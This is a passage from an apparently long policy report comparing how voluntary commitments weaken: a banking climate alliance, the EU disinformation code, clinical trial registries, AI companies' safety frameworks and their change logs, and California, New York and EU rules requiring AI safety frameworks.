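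Many banks say they would rather persuade polluting clients to change than stop lending to them. Sastry and colleagues also tested this and found that members' borrowers were no more likely than other companies to set climate targets. Among 844 companies with emissions data from the European carbon market, those that borrowed mainly from members did not cut their emissions significantly more than the rest.

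Membership improved the banks' reputations. Their average score for environmental, social and governance performance rose by more than half a notch after they joined (one notch is the step from AA to AAA). Investors had also rewarded chemical companies for joining Responsible Care while the companies continued to pollute.

The study covers only banks in the euro area, while the first banks to leave the alliance were American. It ends about two years after most members joined, when ten of the 34 had not yet set any sector targets. It also can't detect changes that members and non-members both made, for example in response to European regulation. But the alliance was supposed to make its members different from other banks, and by 2023 it had not done so on the measures that matter most.

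*Walking the Talk* (2025) is more encouraging. It surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, and found that banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices. Companies that borrowed from them were also more likely to make green investments. But the survey covers climate initiatives in general, and banks that were already greener may have been more willing to sign.

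### Why the banks left

Political change fits the timing of the departures best. The six American banks all left between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration, although the alliance had made no new demands since the spring. The state investigations began before the election, and American banks had worried about legal risk since at least 2022 without leaving. But legal risk is hard to separate from politics, because the election gave more power to the people who wanted to use antitrust law against banks, even though the law itself did not change.

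Texas ended its inquiries into Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo once they left the alliance. When the asset manager BlackRock quit a sister alliance in January 2025, it explained to clients that membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials.

Fossil fuel lending is profitable, and UNSW BusinessThink's *Why banks’ climate commitments fail to secure intended outcomes* reports that JPMorgan provided $53.5 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2024. But if members were not cutting this lending, the alliance cost them little profit, so lost profit is a poor explanation for the exits. The prospect of losing profit is a much better explanation for the weak rules, since three of the largest American banks had threatened to leave over the only proposal that would have directly restricted fossil finance. Some banks may also have expected membership to cost them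 more as 2030 approached.

The alliance's chair told Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*, that the looser rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy. This explanation has some merit, since a bank can't easily decarbonise its loans if governments do little to decarbonise the economy, and banks had complained about unrealistic targets as early as 2022. But in March 2024, when the economy was already changing slowly, members had voted by a comfortable margin to keep the 1.5°C limit. The difficulty of the targets probably made members more willing to loosen them, while the political threat determined when they did it.

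### What the banks kept

After leaving the alliance, five of the six American banks largely kept their net-zero goals, according to ESG Dive, and the first four Canadian banks to leave said they remained committed to theirs. This suggests that membership had become a bigger problem for them than having a target, since banks trying to escape their targets would have had good reason to drop them when they left. But it is not strong evidence that they believed in the targets, because a target that has not changed a bank's lending is easy to keep.

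Wells Fargo was the exception, and in March 2025 it dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. A group of state attorneys general ended another investigation soon afterwards. The bank kept its goals for sustainable finance and for emissions from its own operations, which interfere much less with its clients.

A year after the closure, *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks and found that they had reduced their climate ambition overall in the past three years. Some had cancelled targets and policies. None of the banks tracked over that period set a new 2030 target in 2026, partly because most already had targets for oil and gas, electricity, cars and steel.

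Companies and governments in general have been steadier than the banks. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 92 percent of the 4,062 it follows had the same or a similar target status as the year before. Banks that still have targets can now revise them without a vote, and the secretariat has stopped its yearly checks of those targets.

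## The European code on disinformation

The European Union made its code on disinformation stricter, whereas the Net-Zero Banking Alliance loosened its code to keep its members and closed six months later. The EU code began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement among technology companies. In 2025 it became a standard against which independent auditors check the companies every year. A few months before that change took effect, the companies withdrew from nearly a third of the measures they had accepted.

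### From the 2018 code to the 2022 code

The first Code of Practice on Disinformation was pure self-regulation. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, it was the first time the industry had agreed on its own standards for fighting disinformation. In 2020 the Commission found that platforms applied the code inconsistently and that there was no adequate way to monitor them. It published guidance on strengthening the code in May 2021, and the signatories agreed on a much more detailed version in 2022.

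The 2022 code has 44 numbered commitments, divided into 128 measures. They cover cutting off advertising money for disinformation, making political advertising transparent, stopping manipulation such as deceptive deepfakes, and supporting users, researchers and fact-checkers. The code also specifies what companies must report. Under the media literacy commitment, for example, a platform reports how many times users saw its media literacy tools.

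Companies can sign up to only part of the code. According to the European Commission, each one files a subscription document that lists the commitments and measures relevant to its services. Because the list is numbered, the measures a platform later drops are easy to count. By contrast, a reader had to compare two versions of a long document to notice that Google DeepMind had deleted its sentence about putting development on hold.

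Platforms often filed poor reports under the new code. Nine academics examined the first set, from early 2023, and found that 55 percent of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) also found that companies had only partly met their reporting duties. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), by EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, assessed Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok on eight core commitments for the first half of 2024. It found a "clear gap" between what the companies had promised and what anyone could verify, Euronews (2025) reported. Companies may have done little to carry out many of these commitments, although a missing answer does not prove that a company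 did nothing.

### Twitter's exit

Twitter's first report was the weakest. EUbusiness reported that it contained little specific information and that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, was "disappointed" by it. Twitter left the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who announced the exit, wrote, "You can run but you can't hide", according to UPI's *Twitter withdraws from EU's disinformation code*.

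Breton was referring to the Digital Services Act, which began to apply that August to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

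The Commission eventually fined the company, by then called X, for breaking the Digital Services Act. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) records a fine of €120 million, the first under the act. X had been free to leave the code, but leaving did not release it from its legal duties.

### What the conversion changed

The signatories had written in the preamble to the 2022 code that they wanted it to become a code of conduct under the act. They formally asked for this in October 2024, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025). The Commission agreed on 13 February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July.

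Joining is still voluntary. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, announced that a French group working on climate information had joined in October 2026. One attraction was that many civil society groups have no other direct contact with the large platforms. But for the platforms themselves, the conversion had three important effects:

- Auditors must check each year whether a very large platform has kept the commitments it accepted, as well as whether it has obeyed the law, as Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains.
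- If the auditors find problems, the platform has a month to deal with their recommendations and must report to the Commission.
- The European Commission may treat full adherence to the code as an appropriate way of reducing risk under the act.

The Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it decides whether a platform is managing its risks properly, and that decision can lead to a fine. But breaking a commitment is not automatically illegal. A platform can also refuse a commitment, though it may then have to show that its alternative works at least as well.

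### What the platforms dropped

On 22 January 2025, three weeks before approving the conversion, the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared them with those from 2022. The group, which has signed the code itself, counts 132 measures because it includes four commitments that have no separate measures. On average, services accepted 77 of them in 2022 and 53 in 2025, a fall of 31 percent.

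The totals below come from that comparison, and the figures for the two topics come from an earlier set of slides, Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025).

| Service | All measures, 2022 to 2025 | Fact-checking | Political advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 to 47 | 11 to 0 | 4 to 2 |
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 to 21 | None in either year | 4 to 2 |
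| YouTube (Google) | 77 to 58 | 11 to 0 | None in either year |
| Google Search | 70 to 55 | 9 to 0 | None in either year |
| Google Advertising | 69 to 42 | None in either year | 24 to 0 |
| TikTok | 114 to 72 | 11 to 8 | 24 to 0 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 112 to 96 | 11 to 9 | 24 to 21 |

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, also dropped every fact-checking measure and more than half of its total.

A count like this gives a promise to attend meetings the same weight as a promise to pay fact-checkers, which probably makes the retreat look smaller than it was. Across all the services, the number of measures fell by 64 percent for fact-checking, 55 percent for political advertising and 52 percent for support for researchers. Measures on running the code itself fell less, by about 5 percent for its permanent task force and roughly a fifth for monitoring.

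### The reasons they gave

Google said the fact-checking commitments were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce the risk of disinformation. It said it offered users other ways to judge accuracy, but did not name them in its subscription document.

LinkedIn said fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. Yet in its 2024 risk assessment, it rated election misinformation and related dangers as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. LinkedIn may have meant to keep using fact-checkers without having to prove it to an auditor.

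It was more explicit about dropping its commitments on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and arguing that such terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code is more specific than the act, and therefore easier to audit. This reply is persuasive for media literacy, where the auditor can check a number, but less so for safe design, where an auditor could confirm every figure in a report and still not know whether the design was safe.

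TikTok and Google Advertising dropped all their political advertising measures, saying they did not allow political ads. Google had announced its EU ban only two months earlier, ahead of a new European law on such ads. The explanation makes sense for rules on labelling ads that no longer run, but it is much weaker for rules on defining political ads and reporting on enforcement, since a platform needs both to make a ban work. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during Romania's elections. TikTok said it would "endeavour" to keep publishing enforcement figures, a weaker promise than the one it dropped.

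TikTok also added a clause saying it would keep its remaining fact-checking commitments "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". Meta kept most of its own but said it would review them in light of changes such as Community Notes, in which users write corrections to posts. If Meta dropped its commitments, TikTok could drop its own under this clause. By September 2026 Meta was expanding Community Notes, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

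All the platforms withdrew from a commitment to fund an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted their data. The Digital Services Act partly replaces this commitment by requiring the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to data. Detailed rules for that access took effect in October 2025.

### Whether the coming audits caused the cuts

The timing suggests that the approaching audits led signatories to cut measures. In 2022 they already planned to convert the code, yet they accepted many more measures then. They made the cuts when the first audits were months away, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it. LinkedIn named auditing as a reason. TikTok and Microsoft Advertising also dropped a measure that would have let outside auditors check their reports on advertising and disinformation.

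*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European fact-checking network EFCSN, found that some of the cuts officially ended commitments that platforms had ignored for years. Users may have lost little immediately, and the public list became more accurate, but critics could no longer hold the platforms to the commitments they had dropped.

Politics is the main rival explanation. Mark Zuckerberg announced on 7 January 2025 that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, and Donald Trump took office two days before the Commission published the new documents. American and Canadian banks were also leaving their climate alliance that month. Republicans in Congress have since attacked the European codes as censorship, and the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) calls them "allegedly voluntary".

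That phrase has some basis, because a platform that refuses a commitment without a good explanation may have the refusal held against it. But the companies dropped almost a third of their measures, and the Commission approved the code anyway. Democracy Reporting International also points out that the platforms, not the fact-checkers, always decided whether to delete posts.

Political pressure does not explain very well which companies cut most. Microsoft made the deepest cuts, while Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures even though it had broken with fact-checkers more publicly than any of the other companies. Meta's services provide a small test of the audit explanation. WhatsApp and Messenger were in principle outside the act's scope, so audits posed less risk to them. Each dropped three measures, about 9 percent of its total, while Facebook and Instagram dropped 14 to 15 percent.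 The audit explanation predicts this difference, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it.

The approaching audits were therefore probably a substantial cause, though nobody can say how many of the measures would have remained in a different political climate. Cost may also have mattered, since many fact-checking organisations depend on money from the platforms.

### Whether the platforms kept the rest

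The signatories published their first reports under the converted code in March 2026, covering the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The companies still write these reports themselves, but readers can see what TikTok no longer promises because its report marks measures it did not subscribe to in January 2025.

The audits published in late 2025 came too early to test the disinformation code, but they covered a similar code on hate speech, which seven of the largest platforms had signed. KPMG found results for only five. Where auditors gave an opinion, the platforms generally did well on matters such as clear terms of use and cooperation with other groups. They did less well on the central task of reviewing and removing illegal hate speech, and YouTube received a negative opinion. The auditors gave no opinion on Facebook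 or Instagram because the Commission had so many investigations open, so audits may be least useful for the platforms that regulators already doubt most.

The first audits due to cover the disinformation code began to appear in late 2026. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies had not yet published all of that year's documents. It is too soon to say whether auditing has made platforms better at keeping their remaining commitments.

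Even a full set of good audit results could be misleading, because auditors check only the commitments that a platform has accepted. A platform can therefore improve its results by committing to less. YouTube, for example, cannot fail on the 11 fact-checking measures it dropped. The platforms also commission and pay for the audits, although the law sets rules on the auditors' independence.

Researchers can measure what users see regardless of which promises a platform has made. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, measured misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its results were consistent across two periods, which suggests that the problem is a lasting feature of the platforms. This is not a test of the code, however, because the amount of misinformation can stay the same whether or not a company keeps a particular commitment.

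The Commission's enforcement has so far relied on the act's own requirements. In November 2026 it told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In early December it told Meta to make illegal content easier to report, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

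An earlier case shows that the law can still bind a company in an area where it has dropped its commitments under a voluntary code. After dropping all 24 of its political advertising measures, TikTok agreed to legally binding commitments on advertising transparency, with deadlines of up to 12 months. RTTNews' *EU Secures TikTok's Commitments On Ad Transparency As Per DSA* reports that the Commission will monitor whether TikTok complies. TikTok cannot withdraw from these commitments by filing a new subscription document.

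## Public change logs: clinical trial registries and AI frameworks

Cuts to the European disinformation code were easy to count because its measures were numbered. AI frameworks lack numbered measures, so readers depend heavily on each company's change log, a dated record of what changed in each version. These logs are too few and too recent to show whether publishing changes stops companies from dropping promises. Clinical trial registries are a similar system in medicine, and researchers have studied them much more closely.

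### Why clinical trials have registries

A clinical trial tests a treatment by measuring outcomes, such as deaths within a year. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose one or two primary outcomes, which they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and usually several secondary ones. Reporting different outcomes later without saying so is called outcome switching.

Researchers can make a useless drug look effective by picking an outcome after seeing the results and presenting it as their original goal. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its makers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent probability of looking like a success by luck. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

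Public registries are meant to expose changes to a clinical trial's outcomes. Before a trial begins, researchers must enter the outcomes they plan to measure, and the registry records the date. The United States and many other countries require registration by law. Researchers can amend an entry, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, keeps the earlier versions. Hundreds of medical journals endorse CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that allows researchers to change an outcome during a trial if they disclose and explain the change in the published paper. The Seoul commitments set much the same rule for AI frameworks.

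### What happened when someone checked

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. For each trial, the team checked the published paper for the outcomes that the trial's researchers had chosen in advance. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

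The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies, and the team sent the journal a correction letter about each of these trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
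|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, as online comments |

The New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors wrote that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Both journals also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers they published included dozens of unplanned ones.

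Editors at Annals made a better objection, that an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor choice. That is true, but under CONSORT, researchers can already change outcomes if they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun and reported the additions.

The figures for individual journals are rough, especially for the BMJ, which had only four primary outcomes. The team was also judging replies to its own criticism. But it published all its data, and it knew of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Its results fit earlier research. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies; in the median study, 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

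Registries may have deterred some outcome switching, and without them nobody could have counted the switching that still occurred. But a registry can only make a change visible. Someone still has to spend hours looking for it, and someone with power over the paper has to act on what they find, which most of the journals' editors did not do.

### What the companies list

Of the three largest developers, Anthropic keeps the fullest record of changes. Version 3.4 of its policy includes change log entries for all nine versions. The policy's web page links to the earlier versions and, for most of the smaller revisions, to a redline (a copy with the changes marked). As of May 2026, the page had no redline for versions 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites.

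The log is also least informative about the largest change. Its entry for version 3.0, which ended the pause commitment, is two sentences long and refers readers to an announcement. The policy's introduction describes the change more openly, and GovAI published an outside comparison of the old and new commitments.

Smaller changes are easier to miss. In version 2.1 of its framework, Anthropic promised to run exercises to prepare for emergencies, including a pause in training. The governance commitments in version 3.4 include no such promise, and the change log does not mention its removal. Anthropic may still run the exercises. The company also used to promise to publish a new version before any changes took effect. It can now publish on the same day, and the log doesn't mention that change either.

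OpenAI lists twelve changes in version 2 of its framework but calls them "key changes", so it does not claim that the list is complete. It openly acknowledges some of the loosening, stating that persuasion is no longer a tracked category and that safety drills are now a lower priority, and it gives a reason for each. But it omits the looser rules on outside audits and on when to test, and the two raised thresholds described earlier. It also omits the lower threshold for Critical cyber capability, which tightened the framework, so OpenAI did not omit only changes that made it look bad.

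Google DeepMind has explained its revisions mainly in blog posts and footnotes, including the version 2.0 footnote that left out the dropped biology threshold.

Even a listed change can be hard to recognise. Three entries show how:

- In October 2024, Anthropic stopped promising to protect models under its ASL-2 standard against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. It disclosed this under a heading that began "Clarified".
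- OpenAI introduced its competitor clause with the words "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the beta had no such clause.
- Anthropic's log for version 3.1 mentions a change in how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports. This change loosened the policy, but the summary on the web page leaves it out.

A company may sincerely believe it is only clarifying what it always meant, but a reader looking for weakened commitments still has to read the text under the change log's headings.

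### OpenAI's tests on fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed one of the unlisted changes within a day. According to Goldman and Kahn, he objected that version 2 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Overall, though, he was happy that OpenAI had updated the framework.

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at one task. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of weapons knowledge where a score of 50 would be dangerous. If someone trained it further on laboratory manuals, it might score 60. Testing only the original model would miss this danger.

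Adler's criticism is largely correct. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise in the beta to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as base models. In version 2, OpenAI mentions testing with fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it plans to release a model's files. OpenAI still promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. Making that version may require some additional training, but its purpose would be to stop the model from refusing, not to make it better at making weapons.

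In its change log, OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail" about how it draws out a model's abilities. That is accurate, but OpenAI did not mention that it had dropped part of the old method. Goldman and Kahn include no reply from OpenAI to Adler's criticism.

The practical loss may have been small, because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI had ignored its promises to test fine-tuned versions and to have independent audits. It calls the new wording on audits weaker but more honest. Still, if OpenAI had listed these changes, readers would have had reason to ask whether it had kept the old promises.

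### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it released a model under ASL-3. It dropped that promise before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had made the change without drawing attention to it.

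Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. That reply was incomplete, because in the revision Anthropic still promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 and to test any ASL-3 model against them before releasing it. Anthropic dropped the broader commitment in March 2025 and gave its reason in the last paragraph of the change log for version 2.1, which includes the statement "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations".

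The change was public but easy to overlook. On its web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider its thresholds, but not the old promise that this replaced. Obsolete later added a note that a redline linked from the page discussed the change, and a reader commented that the change log also included it.

Anthropic also told Obsolete that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4, which is true. The company said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protection. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to ASL-4, and that the policy did not set these out in detail.

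Obsolete correctly reported that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but Anthropic had disclosed and explained the change more than seven weeks earlier. As with the medical journals, publishing the record was not enough to get the change noticed before the promise would have applied.

### Anthropic's archive of old goals

Anthropic keeps a better record of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of dated goals it introduced with version 3.0. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) archives the full wording of each goal Anthropic has completed, retired or significantly changed. Each entry gives the date the goal was set, the target date, the outcome and usually a reason. The roadmap itself (Anthropic, 2026) also lists every change, with twelve entries between April and October 2026. One of these corrects a mistyped deadline, and readers can confirm the typo because the archive shows the original date.

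Readers can use the archive to check the company's account of its own progress. One goal was to study what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, beginning with a list of the components and costs. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September, saying it had shifted resources to more urgent security work. In October it marked the goal as completed. The old wording included physical security in the project, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not focused on that part.

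Under another goal, Anthropic promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. It retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. It reported that the data checks had found nothing its other reviews missed, so it had stopped running them routinely. That is a good reason to drop a check. But Anthropic had also tested its alignment arguments less than it intended, and readers can see this shortfall because the archive keeps the original goal.

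The archive also shows that Anthropic loosened a commitment in a change it called a clarification. The company had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July 2026 it changed the rule so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the document on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the deadline would move from about 1 April to 30 August. Readers can compare the two rules because Anthropic published both wordings.

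Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check changes to those parts.

### Outside trackers

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies do what they promised. It graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments soon after their February 2025 deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also found that every company's risk thresholds were vague.

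The grades are the group's own judgements, but the number of companies that fell short is harder to dispute. By that December, Meta and xAI had published frameworks and Mistral had not. Public criticism was therefore not enough to make Mistral publish one, and nobody has shown that it led Meta or xAI to publish theirs.

Checking every company by hand takes a lot of work, and software can do part of it. ConductAtlas, which sells alerts about changes to companies' policies, saves copies of web pages and compares them. On 11 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, although the framework had not changed. It reported that the framework "now leads with" a piece on cybersecurity, but the title of a new OpenAI article had only appeared in the "Keep reading" links on the framework's page.

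ConductAtlas had recorded the same kind of change three weeks earlier. That time it correctly called the change editorial, although it said the links were in the document's "reference section". It rated both changes as low severity, so a careful subscriber would probably not have been alarmed.

Missing a real change would be a more worrying error. Both entries give a total of only eight sentences on the page, which suggests that the software was comparing the web page that introduces the framework rather than the framework itself. If so, OpenAI could rewrite the framework without triggering an alert. The number of altered sentences is also a poor measure of a change's importance. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 by editing one footnote, and a program that measured only the amount of altered text would have rated that edit about the same as the addition of a link.

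Software can detect that a text has changed and save the old copy, but a reader who knows what the commitment was for still has to decide whether the change matters. Adler and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* both report the missing promise about fine-tuning, a finding which depended on knowing the earlier text well.

### What a useful change log contains

A useful entry would give readers the information that they otherwise have to piece together from several documents. Here is how OpenAI's unlisted change to its testing could have looked:

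| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Old commitment | Test versions of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse |
| New commitment | Match the testing to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the model's files |
| Effect | Looser for models whose files OpenAI does not release |
| Reason | To be supplied by OpenAI |
| Whether the company kept the old commitment | No, according to an outside comparison |
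| First models affected | Those tested after 15 April 2025 |

A company would find the line on past compliance the most uncomfortable to write, but Anthropic made a similar disclosure in 2024 when it published its lapses alongside version 2.0. The line on affected models would have shown how soon Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025 would apply.

The log should cover every commitment that the company removes or weakens, because listing only key changes lets the company decide what readers need to know. This matters most when the company rewrites the whole framework, since a redline of a complete rewrite is nearly unreadable. A table would work better, with each old commitment next to its replacement, or next to a blank space if it has none. Any shorter summary on a web page should also include every removed or weakened commitment.

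Finally, the company should say who will answer objections and by when. When medical journals published COMPare's letters, the median delay was 99 days. An AI company can release a model in much less time, so it should answer objections to a weakened safeguard before the release.

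## Laws that require AI companies to publish and follow a framework

Before 2026, an American AI company that changed its framework had to explain the change only if it had promised to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made explaining such changes a legal duty on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose almost the same duty from 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by naming the risks that a framework has to cover. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

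### What each law requires

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models' files, the risks of using its models internally, and updates to the framework.

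The thresholds have to deal with "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
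- by evading the control of its developer or user

The list does not include swaying an election. It also leaves out cyberattacks that a human criminal directs with a model's help, although most company frameworks track that danger.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days, but it does not have to give advance notice. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". A company could therefore decide that a small edit, such as the footnote in which Anthropic narrowed its security standard, did not need a justification, and it would be up to the state to challenge that decision.

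The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's law, copies most of California's requirements, including the clause on modifications. But New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten matters its framework must cover, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, which may include further reporting and publication requirements.

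The European code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law that requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must address four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | European code |
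|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| After a change | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Record the change and the reason in a change log, and give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days |
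| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with rules from the new office | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

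The American penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest developer that must publish a framework.

Both state laws became weaker before they took effect. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments of 27 March 2026 cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million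 to the present figures.

Federal law could weaken these laws further. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. California was still deciding how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) listed how detailed a framework must be among the choices the state had to make.

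### Deleting a risk category

Suppose a company that all three regimes cover decides to stop tracking manipulation on 10 January 2027.

In California, the company must publish the new framework and a justification by 9 February if the change is material. It doesn't need approval, and nobody can block the change. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so "we have other priorities" would probably be enough. The attorney general could sue if the company missed the deadline, but not because the justification was weak.

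The 30 days also mean that the company could release a model on 15 January without the manipulation tests it used to promise, more than three weeks before it had to disclose that it had dropped the promise. SB 53 does not specify which version of the framework binds the company in the meantime. The attorney general could reasonably argue that the old one does, because it is still the one on the website.

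Deleting the cyberattack threshold would be riskier for the company, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks. The attorney general could argue that a framework without a threshold for these attacks is not a "compliant document", which is grounds for a penalty. The company could reply that it only has to describe its approach to thresholds, and that it has described an approach with none for cyberattacks. Even if the attorney general won, the company could stop tracking cyberattacks directed by humans.

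The answer is nearly the same in New York. The new office could require the company to send it the framework or publish more about the change, but the act gives it no express power to reject the deletion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would go further by ordering the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". If it became law, New York could for the first time reject a framework because its content was too weak. The company still would not have to keep the manipulation category, because New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

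In Europe, the company could delete the heading from its framework but would still have to assess manipulation as long as it followed the code. If it skipped the assessment, the Commission could treat it as breaching the code, and it could face fines under the AI Act. The company could withdraw from the code, but it would then have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the act. A platform that refuses part of the European disinformation code is in a similar position.

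The American laws therefore protect outsiders mainly against a company that ignores its own framework, and much less against one that rewrites the framework first. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune in September 2026 that it is "totally up to" the companies to choose the rules, and that the only requirement is to follow them. Requiring frameworks to cover named risks stops companies from escaping their commitments by rewriting them, but only if the standard for covering a risk is demanding.

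### How manipulation came back

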